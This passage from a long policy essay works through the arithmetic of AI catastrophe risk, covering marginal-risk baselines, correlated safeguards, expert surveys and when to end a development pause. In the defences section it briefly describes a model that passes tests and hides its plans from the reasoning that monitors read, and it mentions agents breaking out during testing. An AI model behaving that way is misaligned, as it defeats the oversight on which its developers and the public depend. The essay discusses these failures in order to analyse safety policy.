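Nobody can observe either probability. History happens only once, so people live either with the treaty or without it, and they find out only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The outcome is also weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a treaty halved a 10 per cent risk and that it did nothing, and no catastrophe follows. That result had a 95 per cent chance if the treaty worked and a 90 per cent chance if it did not, so their confidence that it worked should rise from 50 per cent to only

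0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

A measure that works can look unnecessary. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out that a flood forecast can lead people to build dikes, whereas a forecast about the Sun does not change how fast it burns hydrogen. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded the money had been wasted. Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few problems, which suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, though both countries used software that others had already fixed. Even this rough comparison would be impossible for a catastrophe that affected every country.

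### What the risk is compared with

"Without the measure" can describe several situations. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands would be 1 per cent if AI did not exist, is 3 per cent with the models people can already use, and will be 3.8 per cent once rivals release their next models. A developer's new model would raise it to 4 per cent.

| Baseline | Risk before the new model | Risk the new model appears to add |
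|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 3 points |
| Today's AI | 3% | 1 point |
| AI that rivals would release anyway | 3.8% | 0.2 points |

All three answers are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer that can change only its own release should use the last, if it has correctly predicted what its rivals will do. A government considering a rule for every developer should use the first, because the rule could affect all 3 points.

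Developers call the added risk "marginal risk". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with older safety-critical industries, which usually compare the risk left after safeguards with a stable standard. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify their baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether a threshold applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's policy, which puts a model at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. If the baseline includes rivals' models, two equally dangerous models could each stay below that level because the other enables the same attack.

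*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends considering marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as developers count the increase in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. Another reason to consider marginal risk is that fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) notes.

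The main objection is that small increases add up when the baseline rises with each release. Suppose every developer may release a model that adds no more than half a percentage point to the current risk. If three developers each release four such models in a year, the total can rise by 6 points without anyone breaking the rule. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a "boiling frog" effect. It also describes a faster version, in which one company weakens its safeguards and many others respond at once.

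A fixed baseline with a limit on total risk would prevent this, but a single company cannot apply it fairly. Once the total reached the limit, the next developer planning a release would have to stop, even if earlier models had caused nearly all the risk. Developers or governments would need to agree beforehand on how to divide the permitted risk.

The post *marginal risk is bs* objects that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's risk should naively be three to ten times lower than the total. If the total were 10 per cent, even a tenth of it would be a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, which no other industry would be allowed to impose. The arithmetic is fair, but a developer's share of the risk can differ from how much risk it would prevent by stopping. If a rival would do exactly the same thing in its place, stopping could prevent none, however large the developer's share.

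### One developer's choice

Consider a developer whose planned system has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If it abstains, a less careful rival may fill the gap with a system that has a 5 per cent chance. If the rival does so with probability *s*, the effect of abstaining, in percentage points, is

4 − 5*s*

When *s* is 0.8, abstaining leaves the risk at 4 per cent, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. When *s* is 0.5, the remaining risk is 2.5 per cent, so abstaining removes 1.5 percentage points. If the rival is certain to step in, *s* is 1 and abstaining raises the risk by one percentage point, to 5 per cent.

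A developer that wants to build can easily persuade itself that *s* is high and that its rival is careless. GovAI warns that companies find it very hard to assess a competitor's model or to know whether its safeguards are weaker. If the developer in the example is no safer than its rival, both systems carry a 5 per cent risk, and abstaining lowers the risk by one percentage point even when *s* is 0.8.

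The calculation also assumes that the rival builds only if the developer does not. Suppose instead that the rival has an 80 per cent chance of building whatever the developer does, and that the two systems would fail independently. The rival then contributes a 4 per cent risk of its own, and the total if the developer builds too is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 7.8%

In this version, abstaining removes about 3.8 points, although the rival is just as likely to build as before. Which version is more accurate depends on the danger. A terrorist needs only one badly guarded model, so a second may add little risk. But if two systems could each escape control, the second adds a separate chance of disaster. GovAI makes a similar point about accidents such as harmful medical advice. These probably increase with the number of users, so a company that copies a rival's weak safeguards adds to the harm.

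Abstaining can also change what the rival does. The table starts from the case where *s* is 0.8 and abstaining has no effect, then adds one invented change at a time.

| What abstaining also does | Risk if the developer abstains | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0% | None |
| Sets an example, so *s* falls to 0.7 | 3.5% | Removes 0.5 points |
| Delays the rival, whose risk falls to 4% as safety research advances | 3.2% | Removes 0.8 points |
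| Deprives the rival of safety methods the developer would have found and shared, so its risk rises to 6% | 4.8% | Adds 0.8 points |

Abstaining can also withhold knowledge from a rival, if building the system would have shown the rival how to make a more powerful one. The example it sets probably has little effect when one company acts quietly, and more when many people learn that others are willing to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed.

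A joint decision to abstain can reduce risk much more than the effects of separate decisions suggest. In the original example, the developer does not reduce the risk by abstaining alone. Neither does the rival, because it would not have built anyway. If both abstain, the risk falls from 4 per cent to zero. Estimates of what one company can prevent should therefore not be used as estimates of what an agreement can prevent.

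### Defences that fail together

Most proposals combine several measures, so the result depends on whether they fail at the same time. Suppose a developer faces a 10 per cent risk and has three layers of defence, such as training that makes the model less likely to misbehave, tests before release, and monitoring. Each layer fails half the time, and a catastrophe happens only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the remaining risk is

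10% × 0.5³ = 1.25%

Now suppose a shared cause defeats all three layers 30 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails half the time overall, so in the other 70 per cent of cases it must fail with probability (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 0.29. The remaining risk is then

10% × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29³) ≈ 3.2%

which is more than two and a half times as high. Tests of each layer on its own would not reveal the difference, because each would still have a failure rate of one-half.

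In the second case, a fourth layer would lower the risk only from 3.2 to about 3.0 per cent, and no number of layers could bring it below 3 per cent. Halving the chance of the shared cause instead would lower the risk to about 2.1 per cent, assuming each layer still fails half the time overall.

A model that understands how its developer checks it is a likely shared cause of failure. Such a model might behave well in training, pass the tests and keep its plans out of the reasoning that monitors read. Commercial pressure is another, since the same executives may shorten the testing, dismiss the alert and approve the release. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far seven alignment techniques share seven ways of failing, and notes that combining techniques with identical weaknesses would add no protection. A measure outside the company, such as security at the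 laboratories that could make a virus, is less likely to fail for the same reasons.

The effect of a layer also depends on the other layers. With independent failures, the first layer removes 5 points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, whichever order the developer adds them in. Two people can therefore agree on how well monitoring works but disagree on how much it prevents, if only one of them expects good tests to come first.

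### What experts estimate

All these examples need a starting probability, which usually comes from a survey. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series since 2016. For the main question in 2023, researchers estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent.

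Other groups have asked about different disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports 272 experts' estimates of the harm from 24 kinds of risk, which the experts revised after reading one another's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its own expert panel from May and June 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* covers a small October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews.

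| Reported by | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI experts, late 2025 | By 2030, dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or harm to society on a similar scale | Mean 21.5% if existing practices continue |
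| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, mid-2026 | By 2100, AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Alliancy | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe this century | More than four in ten gave at least 10% |

These figures refer to different outcomes. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so an event could count as a catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues and still fall far short of mass death. Permanent disempowerment could happen without anyone dying. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". His wording leaves out disempowerment, and it is unclear how much of the 10 per cent refers to extinction.

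The spread of answers matters more than the median. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Halving the risk would remove 5 percentage points for someone whose estimate was 10 per cent, and at least 12.5 for those who answered 25 per cent or more. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change of opinion may have moved the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

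Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied. If none of the others would have given 10 per cent or more, the share of all those invited who would do so would be around 5 per cent instead of 51. That is very unlikely, but the researchers who replied may well care about the subject more than those who did not. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an earlier invitation because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Portfolio notes a possible bias in the other direction, as the survey probably has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. In an extreme case of selection, an audience that chose to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent to a similar question.

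The wording of a question also has a large effect on forecasts. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. These answers differ by 56 years even though the questions describe nearly the same event, so the difference between a 5 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is too small to rely on.

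Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when everyone has read the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got the same figure as the researchers' latest median. The paper warns that the models are probably repeating published polls. People also do this, though to a lesser degree.

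Some experts do not intend their numbers to be precise. Geoffrey Hinton said "nobody knows how to estimate it" when he called 10 per cent reasonable, International Business Times reports. Inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who means it that way should not subtract an estimated 6 per cent risk under a treaty and conclude that the treaty would lower the risk by 4 percentage points.

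In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The objection has force, because one outcome can't show that a forecast of 10 per cent was wrong. But forecasters also make predictions that can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and expects a quarter of that probability to fall by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16 per cent by then. A forecaster who does well on many questions like this deserves more trust about extinction, though skill at predicting accidents may not carry over.

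### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A general estimate of risk is not the "without" probability in the definition, because experts already allow for measures they expect governments to take. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 10 per cent and sees an even chance of a measure that would halve it. If the risk without the measure is *x*, then

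0.5*x* + 0.5(*x*/2) = 10%

so *x* is about 13.3 per cent, and the measure is worth 6.7 points, not 5.

Asking for both probabilities directly is better. Saeri and colleagues came closest to this by having experts imagine one world where organisations continue their existing practices and another where they adopt "pragmatic mitigations".

| Source of risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with existing practices | With pragmatic mitigations |
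|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Taken literally, the experts' estimates imply that ordinary precautions would prevent nearly half of the risk from dangerous capabilities. This is encouraging evidence that the experts do not think the problem is hopeless, but it is a poor estimate of what any particular policy would prevent. The experts received only a brief description of the mitigations, and each may have imagined different ones. Larger risks can also fall by larger amounts. Adding up the reductions would count some harms more than once, since a single attack with an AI-designed virus could belong to several rows.

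The Forecasting Research Institute's experts compared worlds in which progress turned out slow or rapid, for whatever reason. The two scenarios differ by 8 points by 2100, but slowing progress through policy might not have the same benefit. Progress might be slow because general AI is hard to build, in which case the world would be safer without any policy. If governments imposed the slow pace, companies might hide their training runs or jump ahead when the limits ended. A two-year pause would also leave most of the century for rapid progress to happen later. The 8 points are therefore probably too high an estimate for a short pause, and they are little help in estimating the effect of a permanent halt, which neither scenario describes.

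No large group of experts appears to have published estimates of catastrophe with and without an agreed pause. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that included a pause scenario, in which a wave of AI-assisted blackmail led to a treaty against training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. The forecasters also estimated how policy on AI hardware would affect the number of developers at the forefront in 2030. They put the chance of more than ten at 51 per cent in one case and 68 per cent in the other. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

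A more useful forecast would specify who joins the policy, what it prohibits, how inspectors check compliance and what happens when it ends. It would also specify whether a government adopts the policy for reasons unrelated to the danger. Without that detail, forecasters may assume that a pause would happen only after something terrible and so associate pauses with high risk, much as hospitals can seem deadly because their patients are already sick.

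### Near misses and historical cases

Near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face, provide evidence from real events. To estimate a probability from them, an analyst needs to know how often they occur and how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. With 20 incidents a year, the yearly risk is about 2 per cent if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and 0.02 per cent if the chance is 1 in 100,000. Researchers can count incidents, but they have almost no evidence about how likely each one is to become a catastrophe.

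Near misses are more useful for finding the safeguard that most needs strengthening than for estimating what an intervention would prevent. The number of reported incidents is less informative, since a new reporting requirement could double it while making AI safer. A measure could also prevent most ordinary incidents without preventing the rare kind that leads to catastrophe, especially if the rare kind involves a model that leaves no visible trace.

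A near miss can also support opposite conclusions. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. This could show that a faulty machine nearly started a nuclear war, or that a human check worked as it should. Someone estimating the value of that check would want to know how many other officers would have made the same decision.

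History is weak evidence about the overall probability of rare disasters. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that 81-year record is consistent with a yearly risk as high as 3.7 per cent, by the same rule of thumb that applies to a model that fails every trial. We can't tell from the record how much arms control contributed, as opposed to deterrence or luck. We also can't tell from it what would happen with AI, because AI systems, unlike nuclear weapons, may be able to copy themselves and make plans.

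Past cases are better evidence about the smaller numbers in a calculation, such as the chance that a rival releases what one developer withholds. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two graduate students published a copy that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. Withholding the model therefore delayed public access by about six months at most. Training a leading model now costs far more, so students could not repeat this, but several companies probably could.

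MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* challenges developers that consider the risk acceptable to quantify their beliefs, so that others can criticise those beliefs. Developers that justify a release by pointing to rivals need to do this most. Such a company could publicly forecast that a competitor will release a comparable model within, say, six months. Outsiders would soon know whether the forecast was right, and after several of them they could tell whether the company habitually exaggerates how quickly others would take its place.

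## How long to wait under uncertainty

Someone who knew exactly how much a delay would lower the risk would still have to decide whether the delay was worth the harm it caused. If general AI would cure diseases and make people richer, each year of waiting means more deaths from those diseases and lower incomes. How long to wait depends on how fast the risk falls and on whose lives count.

### When a year's delay pays

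The simplest case assumes that only people now alive matter, that a successful superintelligence ends all deaths at once, and that a failed one kills everybody. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), which is 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population.

If launching today carries a 10 per cent risk, the average person has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If people wait a year and the risk falls to *p*, that chance becomes

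0.9925 × (1 − *p*)

which is above 90 per cent when *p* is below about 9.3 per cent. A year's delay therefore pays if it removes about 0.7 percentage points of risk. A ten-year delay pays only if the risk falls below 3 per cent. After 14 years even a perfectly safe launch would come too late, because more than a tenth of the people alive today would have died waiting.

How long it is worth waiting depends on the person and on the assumptions. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying this year gains from the delay only if the risk from AI falls below 5.3 per cent, while a healthy 20-year-old gains even if it falls only to 9.9 per cent.

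| Assumption | A year's delay pays if a 10% risk falls below |
|---|---|
| The simplest case | 9.3% |
| Success adds only 20 years to the 40 that the average person has left | 9.8% |
| Other medical advances have already cut deaths by nine-tenths | 9.93% |
| For each person now alive, 100 future people count equally, and a catastrophe would prevent their lives | 9.993% |
| Delay teaches nothing | It never pays, because the risk stays at 10% |

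If the benefits of superintelligence were slow to arrive, the case for waiting would be stronger, but by less than one might expect. Suppose cures took ten years to follow superintelligence. A year's delay would still postpone them by a year and lead to about as many deaths as if the cures came immediately, only later. The ten-year gap would favour waiting in two ways. Ordinary medicine or existing AI would have more time to find the cures first, and people who would die within those ten years anyway would lose nothing by the delay, while a catastrophe could kill them sooner.

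How long to wait depends most on whether future generations count. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that delaying advanced technology causes an extremely large loss, because so many happy lives that could exist do not. But it concluded that utilitarians should try to maximise safety, not speed. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, which is no worse than one extra percentage point of extinction risk.

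### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk greater wealth is worth. In the model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose journal version came out in 2024, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

v(c) < g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v(c) the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is now about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With g/δ at 10, people should stop once v has risen from 6 to 10.

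How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. When γ is 2, satisfaction is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Satisfaction is then 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become.

With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a 4 per cent risk. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5 and they should not use the AI at all, for either value of γ.

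Jones also considers a single risk taken at the start. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they do not lose their value as people get richer. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if it does, because later generations would live longer too.

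The 91 per cent is not an argument against a delay, because Jones compares using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. Using AI now can be better than never using it but worse than waiting a year, if the risk will be much lower by then. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added pauses to the model, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that pausing is best in some cases.

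### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Society can also adopt a technology gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors in which people learn about a technology's dangers over time. In this model, the best adoption path is gradual and convex, starting slowly and then speeding up, because each year without a disaster gives people more reason to think the technology is safe.

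The most surprising result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* is that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more productive technology does more harm if it goes wrong, so it is more important to learn about the danger before depending on it. Unregulated companies adopt too fast because they do not bear all of the damage. The published version of the paper finds that a rule that applies equally to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the tentative policy conclusion as a tax on machine learning combined with limits in particular sectors.

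This is a good argument for letting AI draft advertisements before it runs power grids. The argument is less useful for a system that could escape during testing, because the danger would come before any sector had adopted the system. The result also depends on how society learns about harms. If people discover them mainly by using a technology, slow adoption delays the discovery, and faster adoption may be better when the harms are reversible.

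### Bostrom's model of timing

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is now or never, launching gives more expected years of life as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. People should accept any risk below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

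When waiting is possible, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and r the speed at which safety work reduces the risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
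| One-tenth | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| Half | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The results are very sensitive to m₀, the annual death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 per cent, which gives the correct average of 40 remaining years but is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. If the starting risk is 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, his death rate gives a p* of 18.6 per cent, so people should launch at once. With the actual rate of 0.75 per cent, p* is 6 per cent and they should wait nearly five years. His model therefore makes short delays look much worse than they are.

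In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes, without showing it, that safety research advances fastest just after general AI exists, when researchers can examine the real system. He recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan also requires the system to be safe to keep and study, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

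Commenters on a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that leaving out future people largely decides the answer. One pointed out that earlier generations reasoning this way would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Another noted that people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not claim that considering only people now alive is the correct moral view, only that it may be part of it. This makes the paper consistent with *Astronomical Waste*, but it also means the paper cannot by itself show when anyone should launch superintelligence.

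### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting can be valuable when one choice is irreversible and more information is coming. They considered whether to develop a natural area. A government that preserves the area can still build there next year, but it cannot restore the area after building. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with better information, option value.

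Suppose success with general AI is worth 10, a catastrophe −50 and not building it 0. At a 10 per cent risk, building now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

so it looks better than never building. Now suppose a year's research would reveal for certain whether the system would cause a catastrophe, and the delay lowers the value of success to 9.5. The developer would build only a safe system, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, more than twice as much.

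Much less reliable research can still justify the delay. If it has a chance *q* of detecting a dangerous system and never wrongly identifies a safe one as dangerous, waiting is worth 3.55 + 5*q*. This is more than the value of building now whenever *q* is above 9 per cent.

One objection is that waiting can also have irreversible consequences. People may die of curable diseases in the meantime, though the lower value of a late success is meant to account for those deaths. A temporary halt could also become permanent. Bostrom considers this most likely under a tightly enforced international ban, because AI development could not continue anywhere else. He adds that if the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may postpone the launch again.

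The force of this objection depends on how much we learn during the delay. If the research exposes half of all dangerous systems, waiting is worth 6.05 and remains the better choice unless the chance of it becoming permanent exceeds 34 per cent. If the research exposes only a fifth of them, that limit falls to 12 per cent. Even so, a ban is less final than extinction because a later government can repeal it.

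Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers that accumulate during a delay. In its model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch no longer exceeds the yearly risk from everything else. If pandemics, wars and other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity, and superintelligence would remove that chance, waiting at a 10 per cent AI risk would be worthwhile only while the AI risk fell by more than 0.09 points a year. Safety research would have to be making almost no progress for the risk to fall more slowly than that.

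A halt is harder to justify if it leaves very capable models in use, since these could help someone make a biological weapon. Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply when general AI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. Halting earlier avoids some of this danger but gives up the chance to study the systems that matter most.

### Choosing when the probabilities are in doubt

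All these calculations start from a probability of catastrophe, which experts disagree about widely. The table continues the same example for three levels of risk, assuming that a year's research exposes half of all dangerous systems. "Regret" is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that level of risk.

| Choice | Value if the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% | Average | Largest regret |
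|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 9.4 | 4.0 | −8.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Wait a year, then build unless research finds a danger | 9.2 | 6.1 | −0.9 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.4 |

Someone who considers the three risks equally likely and maximises expected value will wait. Only the average risk, 13.7 per cent, affects this choice, so two people with the same average should make the same choice even if one is far less certain. The weakness of this rule is that it requires weights that people may have no good basis for choosing.

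A worst-case rule needs no weights. People who follow it assume the highest plausible risk, here 30 per cent, and so never build. But the result depends on which possibilities they include. If never building might leave humanity without a defence against a pandemic that killed everyone, the rule could not separate building now, waiting and never building, because all three would have terrible worst cases. Minimising the largest regret is less extreme. It favours waiting, because building now could be a disaster and never building could give up benefits that could have been gained almost safely.

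A weak version of precaution holds only that doubt about a danger is no excuse for ignoring it, which rules out little except building without safeguards. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on the developer, who might have to show that the risk is below 1 per cent, starting from the highest plausible estimate of 30 per cent. After a year in which research finds no danger, that estimate falls to 17.6 per cent, and it takes six such years to get below 1 per cent. The stronger version therefore recommends a long wait, but not a permanent one. The wait would be longer if each year's research tended to miss the same faults, which seems likely.

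Waiting is the best of the three choices for any risk between about 2 and 28 per cent, so people who disagree widely about the probability could still agree to wait. How they value the outcomes matters more. On Bostrom's assumptions, each person gains 1,360 years of life from success and loses 40 in a catastrophe, so even a very high risk can be worth taking. A better estimate of the risk will not persuade someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the loss of 40 years per person.

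### Ending a pause on a date or on a milestone

A pause can end on a set date, or when developers reach a safety milestone, such as a monitoring method that outside evaluators have failed to evade. A date is easy to check and limits how much is lost by waiting. Rivals may find it easier to accept, because nobody can extend the pause by arguing about test results. But a set date gives companies little reason to do safety work, since the pause ends on the same day whatever they do. They may gain more by preparing for a much larger training run afterwards.

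Suppose each month of the pause costs a company $100 million, and $300 million of safety research would bring a milestone six months closer. Doing the research saves the company $600 million if the pause ends at the milestone, but nothing if it ends on a fixed date. But under a milestone rule, the company would also be willing to spend up to $600 million to gain the same six months by lobbying for a weak test or training its models to pass that particular test. Someone who wants AI stopped for good has an incentive to demand a milestone that nobody can reach.

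Who has to reach the milestone also matters. If everyone may resume as soon as one company succeeds, each has a reason to leave the expensive research to the others. If each company must qualify separately, all of them have a reason to do the research, but they will be tempted to hurry because the first to finish gains a lead. One remedy is to require companies to share safety methods and let all that qualify resume on the same day.

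A vague milestone can also discourage useful work by creating legal uncertainty. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. The milestone should therefore specify the test and who will grade it before the pause begins.

Bostrom's model gives some support to ending a pause based on evidence rather than on a fixed date. When the decision to launch can respond to safety tests, the expected result improves in all eight of his scenarios, though never by more than 3.6 per cent. In one scenario, the average launch comes about a year later and the risk falls from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it comes two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk. The gains over a fixed date are small partly because he assumes infrequent, weak tests, which a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would pass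 80 per cent of the time.

For the same reason, Bostrom thinks rules that allow general AI once it meets safety standards may be better in theory than an outright moratorium, but hard to write precisely. He finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. That protects against a permanent halt, but the length of the pause then depends on the competitor's speed, whatever the safety research has found.

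Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress. This combines a date with a milestone, but Anthropic itself judges whether the milestone has been met. A law could set a minimum period, then require an outside body to confirm the milestone, and let the restriction lapse after three years unless legislators renewed it. The lapse would prevent a ban from continuing just because legislators neglected to revisit it. It would also tempt a rich company to wait three years instead of doing the research, unless the company expected legislators to renew the restriction.
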